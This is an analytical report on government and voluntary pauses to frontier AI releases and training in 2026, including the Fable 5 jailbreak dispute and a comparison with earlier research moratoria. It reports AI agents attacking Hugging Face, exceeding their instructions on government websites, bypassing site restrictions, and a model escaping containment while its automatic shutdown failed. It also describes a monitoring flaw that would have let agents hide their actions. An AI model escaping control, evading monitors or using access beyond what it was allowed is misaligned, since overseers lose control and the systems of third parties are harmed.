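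Officials thought the jailbreak was much more serious. Fox Business describes it as giving access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had passed the level set by Mythos. On this view, someone who could get past Fable 5's safeguards might use the same method to do something no weaker model could, so it did not matter that a weaker model could find the same few flaws.

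That was a reasonable concern on 12 June, but Anthropic has stronger evidence. The company named the models it compared and described the results, which other researchers could then challenge. An American official said the government had run its own tests, but officials did not publish evidence that the jailbreak worked on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

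### Officials allege "recklessness"

The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the export controls. Others said that Anthropic dismissed their concerns and that Amodei was at a wellness retreat when they first tried to reach him. One official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

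Anthropic denied that there had been a retreat. People close to the company said that it had offered other senior staff while Amodei was unavailable, that it had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had given no details in their first call. Amodei eventually joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

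Most of these claims come from unnamed people with an interest in blaming the other side. They conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic could have been willing to repair the safeguards but unwilling to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a threat nobody had explained. Officials who wanted the model offline first would have seen that as a refusal.

Mistrust from earlier disputes made compromise harder. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and officials were annoyed by the growing list of Mythos users. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

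### Uncertain legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law.

The letter had at least two legal weaknesses, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a statute on temporary controls for emerging technology, which may fit better.

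The more basic problem is that using a model may not count as receiving an export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A person using Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that the mere ability to access technology was not a release.

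The government could argue that a model's answers reveal the technology indirectly. A foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. However, the deemed-export rule excludes software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may not make Fable 5 a deemed export.

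The government's case was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might work directly with the model weights, and possibly for users abroad. It was weakest for a foreign student in Boston asking Fable 5 for help with an essay.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives questioned its legal basis in a letter of their own, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued the government five days later.

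Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A court challenge could have left its best models offline for much longer. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans. The Atomic Energy Commission also relied on doubtful authority over private centrifuge research, but it bargained with companies to avoid testing its powers, whereas Lutnick was willing to use his.

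### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts consider impossible for any current model to meet. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

Anthropic then tried to show that it had solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, according to an American official quoted by Axios. The company made further changes. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

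The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations, while Anthropic kept discussing its other partners with officials.

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic might have made a similar repair without an order, since it expected people to find jailbreaks and had a process for fixing them. The government's involvement probably made the repair faster and more thorough, but the final standard was far less demanding than requiring safeguards that nobody could get past.

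Officials gained more from the promises Anthropic made about future models. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power and researchers for joint work, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on releases, so the promises were probably among the conditions for getting the models back.

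Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate jailbreaks. They proposed rating each one by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could discover the technique. Anthropic would presumably have rated Amazon's discovery as minor by these criteria. An agreed scale might have prevented the argument of 12 June, or at least made it more specific.

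### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

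OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 organisations. It gave the names of possible customers to officials, who gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

The company published its objection on the day of the limited launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. The company accepted the request as a short-term step while it helped the administration write a reusable process.

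OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after the administration approved the release. Altman had told staff he hoped to release it a couple of weeks after the preview, so the review took about as long as he expected. OpenAI might have waited for some of that time anyway, since it had planned two more weeks of human testing for weaknesses.

Altman called the review a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, Quartz reported. The model's abilities in programming, biology and cybersecurity had drawn officials' attention, but it is unclear what OpenAI changed. Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, so the public learned less about this review than about the 2024 tests of Claude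 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

### Was OpenAI's pause voluntary?

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no order required it. The company had been discussing the launch with officials since before Anthropic lost its models, so it did not begin cooperating only out of fear.

But when officials made their request, the Commerce Department had just shown it was willing to use export controls against a similar model. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." OpenAI said the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. If OpenAI had refused, Lutnick could have sent it the same kind of letter. A court might eventually have struck the letter down, but OpenAI would have lost sales in the meantime.

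By the definition used here, this was a pause under threat. Wingrove and Metz (2026) also write in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited the release "under pressure". OpenAI's own explanation supports this reading, since the company called the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a longer delay if it refused.

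The threat may not have been OpenAI's only reason for agreeing. Altman was also discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI, which gave the company another reason to stay on good terms with officials. Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for Anthropic, because OpenAI had to postpone sales of a new product, while Anthropic had to take one away from people who were already using it.

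The request also went beyond the 2 June order. Agencies had not yet written the voluntary procedure, and the plan in the order was for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together. In practice, OpenAI supplied the names, but customers needed the government's approval.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told *Fortune* that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said an informal licensing system had existed since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Critics worry that officials could favour some companies over others, because the government has published no criteria and developers have no way to appeal.

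Their description is largely accurate. Anthropic needed a licence, and OpenAI waited for approval as if it needed one too. An administration official told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. That sounds like preclearance, which the order of 2 June expressly does not authorise, although its wording does not prevent officials from using other powers to similar effect.

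There is less evidence of favouritism. Officials restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks of Anthropic's and let OpenAI release it widely after a shorter delay. The difference may reflect Anthropic's poor relations with the administration, but OpenAI had also consulted officials before launch and had not yet put the model on sale. Without published criteria, it is impossible to know how much each factor mattered.

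The administration argues for reviewing such models because they could help criminals and hostile states attack computer systems before defenders have repaired them. Bessent was especially concerned about attacks on the financial system. A short delay gives agencies time to test the safeguards and strengthen their own networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary of the June order, presents cybersecurity and American leadership in AI as compatible goals.

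Anthropic could hardly reject this argument, because it had used much the same one to justify withholding Mythos Preview. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The security argument supports reviewing powerful models before release, but it does much less to justify a 90-minute deadline or a demand that doesn't specify the danger.

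Delays also create security risks. Defenders, including some in allied countries, lost access to the withheld models during the hold, while attackers could still use other models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a less powerful Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. If weaker models can already do this, holding back one strong model protects people only from attacks that the weaker ones cannot carry out.

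### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements with a standard procedure. The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August it met with companies to explain the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

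The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order had not classified it. The order allows officials to classify the tests and keep the threshold secret, which could stop hostile states from learning which abilities worry the NSA. That reason for secrecy does not obviously apply to the general procedure. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

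Some details of the framework leaked anyway. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review of up to 30 days, it would limit which employees could use the model and require secure storage and detailed logs of who had access. Axios does not specify whether these are the government's employees, the developer's or both. If the developer's are included, the review could slow its research as well as its sales.

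Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing models at that stage would avoid a weakness of the 2024 tests, in which the government examined an unfinished version of o1, but it would leave developers less time to fix any problems the reviewers found.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This is a large gap if the purpose is to keep dangerous hacking tools from spreading, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The exclusion makes more sense if officials thought the best open models were not yet dangerous enough to include, or did not want to discourage American companies from releasing open models.

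Secrecy gives the companies at the meeting an advantage over those outside it. A smaller developer cannot easily tell whether its next model will need a review or how to prepare for one. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

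Companies have since released more powerful models. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme that let security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions. It moved the existing Glasswing members into one of the programme's three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026). In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

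It is not clear whether the government reviewed either November model under the framework, or whether a review delayed them. Both would be obvious candidates for review, since they came after models that officials had considered dangerous enough to restrict. The launch dates alone are little evidence either way, because a company that expects a 30-day review can start it while finishing its own tests and still launch on the day it had planned.

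## Who reviews the work when AI companies pause by their own choice?

The companies mostly review the work themselves. In autumn 2026, OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable models and withheld a new one from release, while Anthropic delayed training its next model. There is no public evidence that a government body examined OpenAI's repairs before training resumed, and Anthropic will decide for itself when it is ready to continue. Both companies have given outside evaluators access, but neither has announced giving them the power to require a delay.

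These were not pauses for government review as defined here. They also went against the wishes of President Trump, who told reporters in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's first pause followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The attack became public in July. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

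The security upgrades were not enough, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

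OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Its incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites, and those incidents could easily be mistaken for the cause.

The pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, which the company stopped training, evaluating and running with tools. OpenAI said it would resume after it had confirmed that its repairs worked and had finished more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It abandoned the escaped model and planned to train a new one with better alignment, so that it would behave more as its developers intend.

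These conditions were fairly specific, but OpenAI alone judged whether it had met them. It restarted training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, and did not tell the public until 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed internal use of its most advanced models the same day it resumed training.

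OpenAI justified resuming by saying it had tightened security and cut off frontier training from the internet. It had also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that updated versions of Brotli came out after OpenAI reported the problem.

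The Brotli discovery suggests that the testing was serious, since a superficial check would probably have missed it, but the agents may not have found every way out. OpenAI had also thought its security was good enough to resume work after the first pause.

### What outsiders saw

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to Reuters.

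The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious problems when a company lets them look. However, it took place before the September pause ended and was not a check on whether training should resume. An evaluator could have tested the repairs in late September and published a short judgement before the restart, but there is no public record that anyone did.

Government agencies were involved mainly because OpenAI's agents had used their websites, and the company warned them about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. The agencies could check their own systems, but they could learn little from this about whether OpenAI could safely train its next model.

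Officials also depended on companies and private researchers to tell them what had happened. Transluce, another AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics website in June. The US Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, but its inquiry did not control when training resumed.

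The White House's August framework was aimed at models close to release. OpenAI's problem arose during training, so as far as outsiders can tell, the framework did not fill this gap.

### The model that missed the bar

On 28 September, with training still on hold, OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Persistence makes an agent more useful but may also make it more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

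OpenAI set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. It gave no release date, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as a choice not to release the model at all. In November the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI acted on its researchers' concerns in this case, but it had not always done so. The *New York Times* reported that the company had ignored staff who warned about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the report, which drew on company emails. Internal review can work, but only if the people who want to launch a product are willing to listen to those who object.

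OpenAI proposed a more formal process on the day it announced the delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each increase in capability brings new and complicated behaviour.

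Writing a safety case would force a company to explain why it thinks a run is safe. The check would be much stronger if someone outside the company could read the safety case and reject it.

### Anthropic delays its next model

No accident prompted Anthropic's pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued in September that developers must improve AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, because a company's own safety reports are selective. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as admitting that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

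On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

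Anthropic held back finished models too. It paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable systems. The pause is due to end when the classifiers improve, and has no fixed date. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model helps build its successor. Other research continues, and the pretraining delay did not stop Anthropic from improving its methods or existing models.

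The company had by then given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. How much they have seen of the work done during the delay is unclear, and their access does not give them a veto. Amodei wrote that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

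### A "morally binding" agreement

The White House responded to the autumn's incidents mainly with another set of promises from AI companies. On 29 September, two days before OpenAI resumed training, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their executives met Trump.

As Duball describes it, the agreement has four points. The companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and give the staff who oversee them enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. They are also to have independent auditors assess them, and set up an independent board committee to review reports on how well their internal controls are working.

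An auditor could tell the board that managers had ignored a warning, as OpenAI's managers reportedly had before the Hugging Face attack. The board could then delay a model or replace the managers. But directors work for the company, and the agreement assigns no government body to read the audits or decide whether a paused project may resume.

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that deceive consumers.

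Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was "a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also thought it was in many ways a positive step, though it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was much more critical, telling NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that leads developers to make unsafe decisions.

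Pascal is right that the agreement does little about competition. A company that breaks it may lose some public trust but keeps any lead it gains. The agreement could still be useful if the audits are thorough and the companies publish them, because lawmakers and courts would then know more about which precautions are practical.

Companies also have to be careful about slowing down together, because rivals that agree to produce less may break competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Academic biologists did not have this worry when they called for a shared moratorium in 1974. A company that pauses on its own avoids the problem but lets competitors catch up.

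### How much time did Anthropic's delay gain?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, although he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run can use whatever the company has learned by then.

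The 14-day wait may have a larger effect. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
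|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

All these figures are medians, and the modeled outcomes range widely. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to an AI model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since Anthropic could lose much of its commercial lead while delaying capabilities worldwide by only a few days. The estimate also covers only the delay in capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

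Anthropic also has reasons other than safety to show restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and lead competitors to copy them. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a reputation for caution could help the company with both investors and courts.

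The safety reasons can be sincere despite these motives. If anything, a company that benefits from being careful is more likely to keep being careful. But it also benefits from looking careful, and without an independent account of what Anthropic did during the delay, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it was careful or only looked that way.

### Amodei's case for a government power to pause

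Amodei wants Congress to require some of what Anthropic now does by choice. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

He wants such decisions to follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had made a similar demand in June over Fable 5. He has suggested that a new law could let the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI) decide when a pause is justified.

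Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could stop them from training and deploying more capable models until their safeguards had improved to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too weak. That is a serious problem for Amodei's approach. A limit on computing power would be easier to state and measure, though it would hold back companies with good safeguards.

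They disagree even more about how long a pause should be. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes developers can make the technology safe. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

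Either plan would need a government willing to use the power. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress was at an impasse in September. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said that month that AI regulation would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, which they did in November.

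## What made developers comply?

Developers complied most reliably when they needed something the government could withhold, such as a licence, a grant or a contract. Some scientists waited mainly because they thought their work was dangerous, but a war or the promise of an early meeting to settle the rules also helped sustain the pauses that lasted. Companies rarely delayed a product because of a request alone.

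The thirteen cases below include requests that failed. The entries on money and cost are rough judgements, because few developers have disclosed what a delay cost them.

| Case | Who asked | Power in reserve | Dependence on government money | Developers | Cost of waiting | Delay | Refusals | What the review changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Szilard and other physicists | None | Low | Two main teams | Credit | Under a month | Joliot's team | No government review |
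| Fission papers, 1940–46 | Breit's committee | None over authors | Rising fast | Small field, one main journal | Delayed credit | Up to about five years | None known | Kept papers out of print |
| KMS laser fusion, 1969 | Atomic Energy Commission | Disputed secrecy powers | Low, but needed clearances | One company and state laboratories | Research time | A few months, as Brueckner recalled | None | Secrecy rules in a no-cost contract |
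| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Berg's committee | None | High at universities | Many laboratories | Research time | About seven months for most work | None known | Led to safety guidelines |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | US government | Court order | None | One magazine | Legal fees, late story | Almost six months | *The Progressive* | Nothing lasting |
| Lilly's bulk production, 1979 | NIH | Drug approval | Low | A few companies | Slower production | About four months | None by Lilly | Allowed 150-litre containers |
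| Cryptography papers, 1980s | NSA | Export rules, possible law | Some grants | A few dozen authors | Slight | Usually little | Davida rejected the scheme | Little known |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | US biosecurity board | Future grants; Dutch export licence | High | Two teams | Delayed credit | About six months | None | Clearer text |
| Meta's AI training in Europe, 2024–25 | Irish privacy regulator | Orders and fines | Low | Several companies | Delayed training | 11 months | X had gone ahead | Clearer notices, easier objection |
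| AI safety tests, 2024–25 | US and British institutes | None | Low | A few companies | Delayed sales | None known | Google gave access after one release | Nothing known |
| Planet's war images, 2026 | US government | Operating licence | High | A few companies | Lost sales | About three months | None known | No review of images |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US officials | Export controls | Some federal customers | A few companies | Lost sales | About 19 days | Anthropic, at first | Stricter filter, promises of early access |
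| GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House | Export controls | Talks on a state stake | A few companies | Delayed sales | 13 days | None | Unclear |

### Legal threats

Legal threats explain the companies' behaviour best. KMS, Lilly, Meta, Planet and OpenAI waited while officials held a power that could have hurt them. Google postponed Bard for a European regulator that could fine it, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro before British safety testers had seen it. The 2024 tests are not known to have delayed any OpenAI release, but in 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 testers found little that would have justified a delay.

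Government power could make developers comply even when its legal basis was uncertain. The Atomic Energy Commission doubted its own authority over private research, and lawyers questioned the letter to Anthropic. Even a law that does not exist can deter people. Matthijs Maas writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

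Legal threats cannot explain why physicists waited in 1940 or biologists in 1974. Among companies, Lilly is the main exception, since it stopped its recombinant DNA work in 1974, when no agency had obvious power to make it stop. Legal threats also did not always work. *The Progressive* fought in court, and Anthropic left its models available until it received an order.

### Government money

Dependence on government money explains more about the scientists than about *The Progressive*, which had no government money to lose. The bird flu teams relied on federal grants, and virologists stopped some experiments in 2014 when officials withheld funds. That funding pause lasted about six times as long as the delay to the bird flu papers.

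Money does not explain why the journals held the bird flu papers, or why Cipher Deavours withheld his article on the Enigma machine as a favour. Money can also encourage people to publish. Joliot's team feared that it would lose funding for nuclear power if someone else published first. Adleman turned down NSA funding because he did not want the agency to control his work.

### Fear of a new law

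The prospect of legislation gave cryptographers a reason to design their own scheme in 1980, and it helped persuade biotechnology companies to accept voluntary rules. It does not explain why Lilly complied, because Lilly applied after that prospect had faded. Fear of a law also led AI companies to make weaker promises in 2023, when they agreed to testing but not to waiting for a government's answer.

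Industries in Europe sometimes make similar bargains, regulating themselves to avoid legislation. Political scientists call the threat of government action the "shadow of hierarchy". According to Niclas Meyer, a researcher who wrote about European freight, Héritier and Eckert (2008) treated a credible threat as a main condition for this kind of self-regulation.

Meyer found a case where a credible threat of legislation was not enough. The European Commission wanted companies in intermodal transport (moving goods by a combination of road, rail and water) to agree on rules themselves. The companies believed the Commission would legislate if they failed, and public authorities had considerable control over the process. Self-regulation still did not produce the result the theory predicted.

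A threatened law may have less effect than a licence rule partly because a law usually applies to the whole industry. A company that refuses to cooperate may make the law slightly more likely, but its competitors will share the burden. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, similarly argues that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the consequences often fall on all its companies, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A letter like the one Anthropic received has a stronger effect because the company that refuses bears the consequences alone.

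### Lawsuits and disgrace

Fear of liability probably influenced Lilly, and fear of disgrace fits Amazon's decision to stop selling face recognition to the police in 2020. Fear of disgrace also fits the history of trade associations' environmental codes. Jennifer Nash, who studied these codes, writes that associations imposed them only in industries that the public and officials considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

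However, bad publicity did not stop Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the British tests. A company acting on the two fears can also benefit from looking careful without becoming much safer. After an accident, for example, a company that has signed a code can tell a court that it followed accepted practice, even if it did little to carry out the code.

### Belief in the danger

A shared belief in the danger could explain why the physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 held back, and why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. It does not explain why OpenAI complied with the process while publicly objecting to it. People who agree about the facts can also disagree about what to do, as Fermi and Szilard did in 1939.

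Professional norms encouraged compliance in some cases and discouraged it in others. Fermi and Joliot regarded open publication as part of good science, while many biologists later regarded the 1974 moratorium as an example to follow. A norm of caution also depends on researchers noticing that their work is dangerous.

Sam Weiss Evans, writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes researchers at an American drug company who had spent years building AI models to predict whether molecules were toxic. They had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but had not considered that someone could misuse the models, so they could hardly have asked a government to review that danger. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. They considered it only when organisers of a security conference invited them to speak about it. They then changed the models to look for more toxic molecules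 instead of safer ones. In under six hours, the models produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX.

### Few developers, credit and end dates

A pause should be easier to arrange when only a few developers can do the work. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that pressure to cut corners is weaker when there are few competitors, especially if each sees the others as careful. They also warn that if nine in ten groups are cautious, the tenth may be the most likely to release something dangerous.

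The bird flu case fits the idea that a pause is easier in a small field, because only two teams had to hold back their results. But the 1939 pause also depended on two teams, and it collapsed partly because Joliot overestimated the competition. The number of rivals a developer believes it has may therefore matter more than the actual number. The recombinant DNA moratorium held across many laboratories, so a small field is not essential.

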